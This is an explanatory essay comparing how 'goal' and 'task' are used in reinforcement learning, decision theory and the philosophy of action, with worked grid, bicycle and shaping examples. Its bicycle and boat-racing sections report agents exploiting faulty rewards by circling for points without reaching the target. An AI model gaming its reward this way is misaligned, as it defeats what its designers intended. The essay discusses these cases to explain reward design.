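# Whether "goal" and "task" have settled meanings in machine learning and the philosophy of action

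## What the words mean in each field

Several academic fields use the ordinary English words "goal" and "task" as technical terms. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, researchers express an agent's goal through those rewards and call the problem it faces a task. Decision theorists, who study choice mathematically, mostly work with preferences instead of goals. Psychologists test experimentally whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed. Philosophers of action ask what separates doing something from having it happen to you. They write about ends, aims, desires and intentions, and use "goal" loosely for any of these. People who reason about advanced AI agents borrow from all of these fields, so it matters whether the words have the same meaning across fields, or even within one.

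In everyday speech, a goal is something a person wants and works towards, while a task is a piece of work that someone sets for themselves or someone else. A pupil's task may be to translate a page of Latin while her goal is to leave by four o'clock, and she can succeed at one and fail at the other. A task can also exist before anyone takes it up, but a goal needs someone who pursues it.

A term has a settled technical meaning if the standard works share a definition and everyone who applies it to the same case reaches the same verdict. "Prime number" meets both conditions. Textbooks define a prime as a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and everyone who applies this definition to 91 finds that it is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91. The second condition is needed because two authors can give the same definition and still disagree about a particular robot or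 person, when a word in the definition, such as "reason" or "trying", is as unclear as the term it is meant to explain.

### Reinforcement learning

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) builds up the field's vocabulary from small examples. One of them, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything it interacts with. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including the robot's motors, sensors and battery. The agent is only the part of the control system that reads the battery's charge and decides what to do next.

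The state is the situation the agent is in, and here there are two states, high charge and low charge. In either state the agent can choose between two actions: search for cans, or wait for someone to bring one. When the charge is low, it can also go back and recharge. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, which is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery goes flat and someone has to rescue the robot. A search that starts with a high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. A search that starts with a low charge leaves it low with probability β and flattens the battery with probability 1 − β, in which case the rescuers recharge it to high.

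States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the textbook's notation, the function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that the agent moves to state s′ and receives reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore contain all the information about the past that affects the future.

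What the agent has to make large is the return, the sum of its rewards over time. Usually later rewards count for less. The general form, which *Sutton Book Notes*, a reader's online summary of the book, also sets out, is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the robot picks up two cans, then none, then one, and γ is 0.9, the return over those steps is 2 + 0 + 0.81 = 2.81. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

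Suppose α and β are both 0.5, γ is 0.9, a search brings in two cans on average unless it flattens the battery, and a wait brings in one. Starting from a high charge, always searching has an expected return of 8.75 and always waiting has 10. Searching on a high charge and recharging on a low one gives about 13.8, and no other policy does better. If the penalty for a rescue is set to zero and nothing else changes, always searching rises to 15.5 and becomes the best policy, because a robot with a flat battery is now recharged without a penalty. Changing this one number, which the designers chose, changes what counts as doing well, even though the robot and the office stay the same.

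In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it physically happens inside the robot, because it "defines the task facing the agent". A few paragraphs later, they say the reward signal defines the agent's goal. Elsewhere in the chapter, a task is identified only once the states, actions and rewards have all been chosen. "Goals" also sometimes means the designers' goals. The designers must set the rewards so that an agent that maximises them also achieves what the designers want. These differences do little harm while the robot is penalised for needing rescue. If that penalty is set to zero, designers who dislike fetching a stranded robot have a goal that the agent, in the technical sense, lacks.

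This sense of "goal" also differs from everyday speech in that an agent can have a goal before it has any information about what the goal is. Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a learner that at first knows only which states and actions are possible, not the transition probabilities or the reward function. Sutton and Barto allow that an agent often knows a good deal about how its rewards arise, but their definitions don't require it. They also propose, as the "reward hypothesis", that maximising expected cumulative reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes, though in one exercise they ask students to look for goal-directed learning tasks that MDPs fail to represent.

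### Decision theory

Decision theory starts from an agent's preferences, which rank the outcomes she might have to choose between. Suppose she can compare any two outcomes and her ranking is transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Then for any finite list of outcomes, one can assign numbers that match the ranking, with u(A) greater than u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. Such an assignment is called a utility function. When she chooses between gambles, the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few further conditions, some utility function ranks the gambles as she does by their expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a train journey has utility 10 for her, a bus journey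 6 and staying at home 0, then an even chance of taking the train or staying at home has expected utility 5, so she takes the bus. The numbers summarise her preferences, and we need not suppose that she receives utility, as the can robot receives reward, or that she is trying to get more of it. Her preferences rank all the outcomes from best to worst, and the definitions don't single out any of them as her goal.

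### The philosophy of action

Philosophers of action have worked mostly on a related word, "intention", which has three uses in ordinary English. For example, a woman at a keyboard types intentionally, meaning that the keystrokes are no accident. She types with the further intention of writing an introduction. And last week, before typing anything, she already intended to finish the article by the end of the month. The example is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), which treats the unity of these uses as the central problem of the subject. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) opens with the same division. She found it implausible that the word simply has three senses, and she took the temptation to say so as a sign that philosophers still did not understand the concept. The main theories differ over which use to explain first.

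In a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson says that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, moral views, passing fancies, and "public and private goals and values", so far as these are attitudes towards kinds of action. On this reading, a goal is one sort of wanting, and it need not involve judging that the thing is worth doing. A man may, for example, have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it a good idea, even as he gives in.

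Davidson called the attitude and the belief together the primary reason for the action, and he held that this reason also causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates why with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would give him a reason for the trip, but he went for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused the trip, while the desire for soda did not.

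A reason of this kind explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action with several descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains the action when it is described as flipping the switch, but not when it is described as alerting the prowler.

Davidson himself raised a well-known difficulty for the causal part of the theory. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief have to cause it "in the right way", and philosophers have proposed many accounts of what that way is without agreeing on one.

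Anscombe started instead from intentional action. For her, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social because it looks to what people can ask one another. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully reply that she was not aware of doing the thing, or if the movement was involuntary. It does apply if she replies "for no particular reason". Here too, the description of the action matters. An extract in *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame, describes a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's. The question "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" does not apply, even though he is sawing Smith's plank.

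Asking "Why?" repeatedly about an action shows how its means and ends are ordered. In Anscombe's best-known case, a man is moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is working the pump to supply a house with water, which he has been told is contaminated, and he is supplying the water to poison the people who live there. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of what he is doing and an intention with which he does the things named before it. Anscombe added a condition that is useful for checking claims about someone's purpose. If a man says that he does P in order that Q, he must treat the remark "But if you do P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with his having that intention. If he treats the remark as irrelevant, Q was not his purpose in doing P.

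Whether the test could settle disputed cases depends on how precisely the special sense of "Why?" can be defined. Anscombe saw that the definition might be circular, because explaining that sense requires the notion of a reason for acting, which is the notion in question. An answer can mention something earlier that explains an event without giving a reason for acting. Someone asked "Why did you knock the cup off the table?" might say, "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump." This explains the event but gives no reason for acting. "He killed my father", in answer to "Why did you kill him?", also mentions something earlier, but it does give a reason. Anscombe therefore defined the relevant sense by describing the range of answers it admits. Her critics have a separate worry about what the answers prove, because asking someone why she is doing a thing tells her that she is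 doing it, and her answer may draw on something she has only just learned.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gave priority to the third use, intending to do something later. He argued that people are planning creatures, and that their intentions are typically parts of larger plans they use to coordinate their activities over time and with one another. Someone who finds two holiday resorts equally attractive has to settle on one, and then she can stop deliberating and look for a hotel. Desire and belief alone do not settle what a person will do. A woman may want her teeth cleaned and believe that this requires a trip to the dentist, but not go until she forms the intention to go. Bratman concluded that an intention is a distinct state of mind that cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs, and that a person's intentions, unlike her desires, should fit together with one another and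 with her beliefs.

Davidson later accepted part of this view. He had supposed that once he understood acting with an intention the rest would be simple, but he later wrote that intending was the hardest of the three to understand and that the others depend on it. Philosophers who follow Anscombe resist this conclusion. Some of them hold that intending is not a separate mental state, and that a man who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already, in a weak sense, on his way. Their opponents reply that some plans require no steps beforehand, such as a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow afternoon.

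### Desire, aim and intention in one example

Suppose Ruth would like to visit her brother on Saturday and would also like to spend Saturday in bed. These are desires, and it isn't irrational to have both, though she cannot satisfy both. On Thursday she decides to visit him and picks the 9:10 train, so she now has an intention. She turns down an invitation for Saturday and stops weighing the two options, even though she wants to stay in bed as much as she did before.

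On Saturday Ruth is late and runs for the train. Catching it is now her aim, meaning something she is trying to bring about, and she also intends it. From the platform she rings her brother in case he can collect her at the other end. She expects no answer and has already planned to take the bus. She is trying to get a lift, so that is one of her aims too. But she has not settled on getting it and her plans for the day do not depend on it, so on an account like Bratman's she can aim at the lift without intending to get it. Philosophers who think that people intend whatever they do intentionally would have to disagree, at least if the call succeeds. If a stranger on the platform asked Ruth what her goal was that morning, she could name the train, the lift or the visit, and any of these answers would be acceptable in ordinary English.

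## A grid agent that never enters its goal square

Many practice problems in reinforcement learning use a grid in which one square is labeled "goal". The agent moves one square at a time, and the episode (one run of the problem) ends when it enters the goal square. Suppose entering this square gives a reward of 1. The agent starts three steps away, on a square that gives a reward of 0.1 for every step it stays there, and all other moves give no reward. The best policy then depends on the discount factor γ.

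With γ = 0.95, staying for ever returns 0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1/(1 − γ) = 2. Walking straight to the goal square gives no reward on the first two steps and 1 on the third, so it returns γ² ≈ 0.90. Staying for a while first gives a return between the two. Under the best policy, the agent therefore never enters the goal square. Even an agent that starts right beside it should turn round, because walking two steps back and staying there returns 0.95² × 2 ≈ 1.81, while stepping onto the goal square returns only 1.

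With γ = 0.8, staying is worth 0.5 and going to the goal square is worth 0.64, so the best policy is to go. This is true for any γ between about 0.41 and 0.87. Above that range, the small rewards add up to more than the single large one. Below it, the delay makes the large reward worth less than the small ones. The rewards are the same in every case, so they determine what the agent pursues only in combination with a rule for adding them up over time.

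### Reaching a square and maximising return

Researchers could describe this agent's goal as reaching a particular state, the goal square, or as maximising return, which at γ = 0.95 it does by keeping away from that square. Sutton and Barto use the word both ways within two pages of their first chapter. They describe a man making breakfast who has goals such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator, and on the next page they say that the reward signal defines the goal.

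Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) write in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* that the word "goal" "lives a conflicted life" in the field's terminology. They find it limiting to define a goal as maximising return, and their subject, curiosity about a particular thing, helps to explain why. Suppose someone reading a detective story wonders how a dark stain got onto a wall. Once she has read that somebody threw soup at it, she has what she wanted and has no reason to read the page again. A fixed reward for reading that page would bring her back to it repeatedly, as a rat keeps pressing a lever that delivers food.

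Sutton and Barto connect the two uses through the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. In their textbook's chapter on Markov decision processes, they write that every goal or purpose "can be well thought of" as an attempt to maximize expected total reward. This is a weaker claim than saying that every goal is such an attempt. In lecture slides for the textbook, they ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

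Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the hypothesis among the field's dogmas but concede that it does not deserve the name. They write that Sutton meant it to organise people's thinking about goals, and that it led to many of the field's best-known results.

Someone who accepts the hypothesis can reply that labeling a square "goal" does not make reaching it the agent's goal. If the designer wants the agent to go there, she has chosen the wrong rewards and should stop rewarding the agent for standing still. Without those rewards, the agent walks to the goal square for every γ between 0 and 1.

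This answer depends on distinguishing what the designer wants from what the agent maximises. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws a related distinction. It calls a goal subjective if the agent that ranks the policies also does the maximising, and objective if a separate agent does the maximising. A designer who ranks policies by whether they reach the goal square has a goal, but at γ = 0.95 the agent is maximising something else.

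### Goals as sets of states

In classical planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, a program works out a sequence of actions before any are carried out. Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a goal in this field is typically a predicate on states, which is a condition that each state either meets or fails to meet. Given the condition "the agent is on the goal square", a planner looks for actions that make it true and finds the three moves. The payments for staying put make no difference, because the condition does not include them, and there is no discount factor. Planners can take such things into account separately. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) lets users specify both a goal, which is the end state of a plan, and preferences, which are further costs to keep low along the way.

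Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, add a condition about the agent by defining a goal as an "equivalence set of world states" that the agent, in a given situation, desires to achieve through its own action. The states are equivalent because they differ only in ways that do not matter for the goal, such as the temperature of the room when a robot's goal is to have its hand at a certain position. A wish for a sunny day is not a goal on this definition, because the agent cannot make the day sunny.

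Increasing one's reward is also not a goal in this narrow sense. Rolf and Asada argue that it specifies no particular value to reach, so the agent can never finish achieving it. Sutton and Barto write that a reinforcement learning agent is always trying to increase its reward and need never reach the maximum, but they still call increasing reward its goal.

Rolf and Asada derive an agent's desires from its rewards, or from the rewards it expects later. On that basis, the goal square is a goal for the agent with γ = 0.8 but not for the agent with γ = 0.95. It is less clear whether the reward square is a goal for the second agent. If the agent starts beside the goal square and has to walk back, the reward square seems to meet the definition. If it starts on the reward square, it only has to stay there, and it is unclear from the definition whether keeping a state counts as achieving it.

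### Goals as inputs to a policy

An ordinary policy chooses an action based only on the state. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), gives the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. Designers who train such a policy on the grid can send the agent to the labelled square in one episode and to a corner in the next without retraining it.

The idea goes back to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues developed it into universal value functions. A value function gives the expected return from each state under some policy. A universal one, V(s, g), takes the goal as a second input, so a neural network trained on some goals can estimate values for others.

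*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents of this kind, especially ones that set goals for themselves. It starts from a psychological definition of a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. It adapts this definition for a learning program as a pair, g = (z, R). The goal embedding z is a compact code for the goal, such as a pair of coordinates, an image or an encoding of the instruction "find a red object or a wooden one". The achievement function R measures progress towards the goal.

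For the grid, z could be the coordinates of the goal square, and R could be 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere. The goal depends on both z and R. If two robots had the same target coordinates, but one had to come within a centimetre of the target and the other within a metre, they would have the same embedding but different goals.

The agent in the opening example has no such embedding. Its policy takes only the state as input. Colas and colleagues point out that an agent in a traditional problem receives rewards for what it does but has no access to the reward function. So the grid agent has a fully defined goal by Sutton and Barto's standard, but it represents no goal in the sense that Colas and colleagues took from psychology.

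They also warn against confusing goals with tasks. They use "task" to mean a particular Markov decision process. Two tasks can differ in any part of that process, such as the transition probabilities or the starting states, but changing the goal changes only the reward function. If the designer puts a wall across the grid, the agent has a new task but the same goal. Sutton and Barto, by contrast, say that the reward defines both the goal and the task.

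Whether the agents with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.8 face the same task depends on whether the discount factor γ is part of the Markov decision process. Colas and colleagues list the parts of the process as states, actions, transitions, starting states and rewards, and introduce discounting later as a way of adding up the rewards. Taken literally, this means that both agents face the same task, even though the best policy for one is to stay and for the other to go. Many other authors count γ as part of the process, which makes these two different tasks.

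### Goals as programs

Some goals concern a whole course of behaviour. Gareth Wild set himself the goal of parking in every space of a supermarket's car park. His position on the last day would not show whether he had managed it. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, the cognitive scientist Guy Davidson, with Todd and colleagues (2025), uses Wild's case to argue for a richer definition, in which a goal is a program that takes an ordered record of the agent's states and actions and returns a score.

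To see whether programs could capture goals that people actually invent, researchers asked participants to explore a virtual child's bedroom full of toys and make up a game for one player. They translated 98 games by hand into a language they derived from PDDL. Each program specifies what has to happen in the game and how to score it, and some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. One game includes throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A condition on the block's final position could not express this, because the block could reach the same position in other ways.

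The participants reused a small number of structures. The five most common made up almost half of all occurrences in the programs, while half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates new programs of this kind, and 100 people rated the games. The generated games whose general make-up was most like that of the participants' games did about as well as the originals, and the other generated games seemed less human-like to the raters.

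This is good evidence that programs can describe the rules of invented games, but weaker evidence about goals in general, because the instructions required every game to have a scoring system, and the researchers left out six games that were unclear or under-specified and two that were too complex. They defend the scoring requirement by arguing that any goal can be scored by rewarding its achievement. But they admit it is not obvious how to write a program for "I want to do well in school".

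For the grid, one program could return 1 if the record contains a visit to the goal square and 0 otherwise. Another could count the steps spent on the starting square. Both programs would be goals in this sense, though only the first involves reaching a destination.

### Reducing every goal to reward

A defender of the reward hypothesis can treat all of these definitions as special cases. She can turn a predicate into a reward by giving the agent a reward of 1 when it first makes the predicate true and 0 at every other step. Colas and colleagues describe the achievement function as a reward function that depends on the goal, and the programs of Davidson and colleagues produce rewards directly. Where the past matters, she can add it to the state. The state for the car park would include a list of the spaces already used. For the detective story, it would include what the reader knows, and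 the reward would come only when the reader learns the answer.

The translation also settles questions that the original goal, "be on the goal square", left open, such as how much certainty to give up for speed. Suppose the designer removes the rewards for staying put and gives the agent a second way to reach the goal square, a one-step jump that succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the episode. The jump has an expected return of 0.8, while the safe walk is worth about 0.90 if γ is 0.95 and 0.64 if γ is 0.8. The agent should therefore walk in the first case and jump in the second. The reward and the discount factor together determine this tradeoff, whether or not the designer had a view about it.

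Abel and Ho compare rewards to syntax, the form of a sentence, and say that a reward function's meaning is the preferences over policies it represents. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If the designer of the original grid multiplies every reward by ten, the policies keep their order, so on this view the goal is unchanged. Adding or subtracting a constant can change the order, though, because the agent can end the episode and stop the rewards. If she subtracts 0.1 from every reward at γ = 0.95, staying is worth 0 and walking to the goal square is worth about 0.62, so the agent walks there.

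On this view, the reduction preserves the ranking of policies if some reward function can represent it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which one can. The reduction also makes a ranking easier to use, because when rewards depend only on the current step, a program can calculate each state's value from the values of the states that may follow it. Many learning algorithms rely on this.

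Rolf and Asada argue for a translation in the opposite direction. They claim that one can rewrite any reward function in terms of goals, using the formula

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

Here c is the context, such as a camera image, and a is the action. The function h selects a goal from the context, f gives the effect of the action, and the first term penalises the distance between them. In a robot that reaches for things, h(c) might be the position of a cup and f(a) the position of the hand. The other two terms account for any remaining difference.

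Rolf and Asada applied the method to recommending news articles, where the goals it found served as compact descriptions of the data and did better than standard alternatives. But the formula does not guarantee that the agent does best by reaching the goal that h assigns to it. The term e₁ is the same for every action and cannot affect the choice, but e₂ can. Suppose h(c) is 1, one action has the effect 1 and another has the effect 3. The first action scores 4 higher on the distance term. If it scores 5 lower on e₂, the agent does best by choosing the second action and missing its supposed goal. Describing an agent's rewards in terms of goals therefore does not show that it is trying to reach them.

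When goals are reduced to reward, the main loss is their structure. Abel and Ho give the example of someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and also wants to avoid injury. People combine such goals easily, and they change their training when they learn that stretching prevents injuries. Suppose a runner receives a reward of 1 for finishing and another 1 for staying uninjured. Finishing with an injury earns her the same total as staying safely at home. A reward given only for doing both would represent the combined goal correctly, but the designer cannot get it by adding the two existing rewards. Researchers have found rules for combining rewards with "and", "or" and "not" that partly repair this loss, though the rules need some extra assumptions.

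Goals that rank policies in roughly the same way can also differ in how easy they are to act on. Eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly equivalent, but Abel and Ho suggest the second is a better starting point for a plan, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that defining every goal as the maximisation of future reward is insufficient both for people who tell machines what to do and for agents that set tasks for themselves. The grid illustrates the problem for people. Someone who saw only its rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, without the label, would have no reason to think the designer wanted the agent to leave its starting square.

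## A bicycle program whose subgoal made it ride in circles

The grid agent stayed away from its goal square because it received rewards elsewhere. An agent can also fail to reach its goal because its designers reward it for getting closer. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reports this problem in a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle.

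The program first had to keep the bicycle upright, which Randløv and Alstrøm counted as learned once it could balance for 1,000 seconds. Then it had to ride to a target 1,000 metres away without falling, using one neural network for balancing and another for steering. A reward only for arriving would have taught it very little, because a beginner steering more or less at random almost never arrives. So they also rewarded it for getting closer to the target, which made getting closer a subgoal in the ordinary sense of a step on the way to something else.

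In their first experiments, the researchers rewarded the program for driving towards the target but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

On each lap, the bicycle earns reward while it approaches the target and is not penalised while it moves away. Suppose it earns one point for every metre by which it gets closer. Riding straight to a target 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points. A circle with a radius of 50 metres earns about 100 points a lap, so after ten laps the circling bicycle has earned as much as one that arrived, and it can keep earning. Per metre ridden, though, the straight route earns about three times as much until the bicycle arrives. An agent that discounts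 later rewards heavily enough should therefore ride straight, even with this faulty reward. Randløv and Alstrøm also pointed out that circles of a certain radius are very stable for a bicycle, so the program may have started circling partly because it helped the bicycle stay upright.

Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get the program to ride to the target. Their abstract uses "goal" for a place to drive to, and describes the reward function as "independent of the task the agent tries to learn to solve". Sutton and Barto say that the reward defines the task, so in their terms the two could not be independent. Randløv and Alstrøm evidently use "task" for what they wanted the program to do.

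### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

The word "shaping" comes from behavioural psychology. A trainer who wants a pigeon to peck a disc may first reward it for turning towards the disc, later only for approaching it, and finally only for pecking. In reinforcement learning, designers usually add a bonus F to the ordinary reward R and, unlike the trainer, leave it in place, so they need to know which bonuses are safe.

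Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that always is. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the target. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that every policy that is best with such a bonus is also best without it, and the other way round.

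An agent moves in a loop between two states, Far and Near, with γ = 1. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for moving from Far to Near and 0 for moving back, the agent receives 1 on every circuit. If the reward is instead the change in Φ, with Φ(Far) = 0 and Φ(Near) = 1, the agent receives 1 − 0 = 1 for moving to Near and 0 − 1 = −1 for moving back, so the total for a circuit is 0.

The formula contains γ because the agent discounts the second move. With γ = 0.9, the move to Near earns 0.9 and the move back earns −1, which is discounted to −0.9, so the sum is again zero. If the designer left γ out of the formula and rewarded the agent with the plain difference in potential, a circuit would again earn a small net reward, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

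Klassen works through a longer example without discounting. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the last move, to the goal, has a reward of 100, so going straight there returns 97. If each move forward also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back add up to 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can collect this again and again without limit. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, each step back also loses 3, so the same two moves add up to −2, as they did before the bonus was added. The straight route now returns 106, and a route with one extra step back and forward returns 104, up from 95. Every route from the start to the goal gains 9, so their order is unchanged.

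The general proof depends on the same cancellation. Over two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels, as do all the intermediate potentials over many steps. The last term shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If γ = 1, the designer has to make sure that the episode ends and give the final state a potential of 0. In both cases, the remaining term is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The bonus therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so optimal policies stay optimal and nearly optimal ones stay nearly optimal.

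A potential can also mark subgoals. In one test problem, an agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The state includes the number of flags collected, n, and the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is the estimated number of steps needed. If t is 50, the potential rises from −45 to −35 with the first flag, and each later flag adds another 10. If the agent could lose a flag, losing it would lower the potential by 10.

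Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary unless one assumes more about the problem. Any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best. A bonus without this form can still be harmless, for example if the agent cannot turn round. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a harmful case from a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. A program learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. If the points had come from a potential that counted the targets knocked over, the boat would have lost those points whenever the targets reappeared.

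Whether a potential-based bonus changes the agent's goal depends on the definition. Read literally, Sutton and Barto's definition makes the original reward, R, and the reward with the bonus, R + F, different goals. For Abel and Ho, they are the same goal because they rank policies the same way. Someone trying to work out an agent's rewards from its best policy alone cannot tell whether its designer used such a bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which results stay the same under different changes to a reward function.

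The agent also learns something different from a potential-based bonus than from the one that made the bicycle circle. Many programs store Q-values, which estimate the return from taking an action in a state and then following some policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potentials makes the same updates throughout as one that starts without them and receives the bonus. A potential-based bonus for getting closer is therefore equivalent to an initial guess that being closer is worth more, which the learner can correct. With the bicycle's bonus, more experience of circling only confirmed that circling brought reward.

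### Options and separate rewards

Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one policy chooses among others, use "subgoal" in a different sense. In 1999 Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed letting agents choose among options, which are courses of action that can last many steps. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a stopping condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. A delivery robot might have an option for leaving an office. The option can start anywhere in the office, its policy steers the robot to a door, and it stops once the robot is in the corridor. A higher-level policy then chooses the next option.

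This definition does not include a goal, and an engineer could write the option's policy by hand. If a program has to learn that policy, the designer can make an intermediate result the subgoal and set a separate reward for it, such as 1 for reaching the corridor. That reward trains only this policy. The higher-level policy learns from the original reward.

With this arrangement, Randløv and Alstrøm could have given their program an option to ride toward the target that ended once the bicycle was 50 metres closer. Riding back and choosing the option again would have earned nothing at the higher level, where only reaching the target was rewarded.

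Separate rewards also have a drawback. Suppose the office has two doors. The nearer one is 2 steps away, but the mail room is another 10 steps from there. The other is 4 steps away and only 3 steps from the mail room. A policy that learns to reach the corridor quickly takes the nearer door, and the robot walks 12 steps when 7 would do. The policy is the best one for its subgoal, and the higher-level policy may be choosing the best of its options.

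In a related example from Abel and Ho, a rat knows two routes to a big cheese. One is the best route that also collects a small blue cheese, and the other is the best that also collects a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route.

### Where recent systems get their subgoals

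Designers of hierarchical systems have often chosen subgoals by hand or written programs that look for bottlenecks, such as doorways, that many successful routes pass through. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 survey by Martin Klissarov and colleagues, covers methods that find subgoals from a program's own experience, from stored data, or with the help of large language models. Klissarov and colleagues think it is still unclear what makes one way of dividing up a problem better than another.

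MaestroMotif (Klissarov and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to build skills for the dungeon game NetHack. People describe each skill in words. A language model judges which of two game situations better fits the description, and the system turns many such judgements into a reward for learning the skill. A language model also writes the code that determines when each skill can start and stop. Reinforcement learning trains the remaining part of the option, its policy.

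An agent built from language models can also have subgoals without a separate reward for them. In Plan-and-Act, a 2025 system by Lutfi Eren Erdogan and colleagues for carrying out instructions on websites, one model writes a plan of high-level steps and another turns the steps into actions such as clicking and typing. The first model can revise the plan as new pages appear. A subgoal here is text that the second model receives as input, much like the goal g in a goal-conditioned policy.

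### Means in a plan

In Bratman's theory, people's plans are usually partial, but someone who intends an end must eventually settle on the means. If Ruth decides on Thursday to visit her brother on Saturday, she can put off deciding how to travel, but not indefinitely. If she believes she can visit him only if she chooses a train now, it is irrational to keep intending the visit without choosing one. She can fix this by choosing a train or giving up the visit. It doesn't follow that she ought to take the train, because the visit may have been a bad idea.

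If her brother calls to say he will be away, Ruth no longer has a reason to run for the 9:10, unless the journey also serves another purpose, such as returning a book to a friend in the same town. Bratman thinks it is often sensible to stick to a plan without reconsidering it at every small piece of news, since deliberation takes time. But once Ruth has given up the visit, she should also give up her plan to catch the train.

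Classical planners come closest to this pattern. If the user changes the goal, the planner produces a new sequence of actions without the steps that served only the old goal. Plan-and-Act can do something similar when it revises a plan, if the planning model detects the change. An agent that follows a fixed list of steps will keep following it after the goal changes.

If someone cancels the delivery while the robot is still walking to the office door, and its option stops only in the corridor, the robot goes there anyway. *Reinforcement-Driven Shaping of Sequence Learning* describes robots with a comparable feature, an "intention" that stays active until a "condition of satisfaction" ends it. Bratman's intentions can also end because the reason for them has gone. Sutton, Precup and Singh suggested making options more flexible by comparing, at every step, the expected return from continuing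 with the expected return from switching to another option. With this rule the robot can turn round in the middle of the office, but only if its estimates already reflect the cancellation. If it has to learn from experience that deliveries no longer earn reward, it will keep walking to the door until the estimates change.

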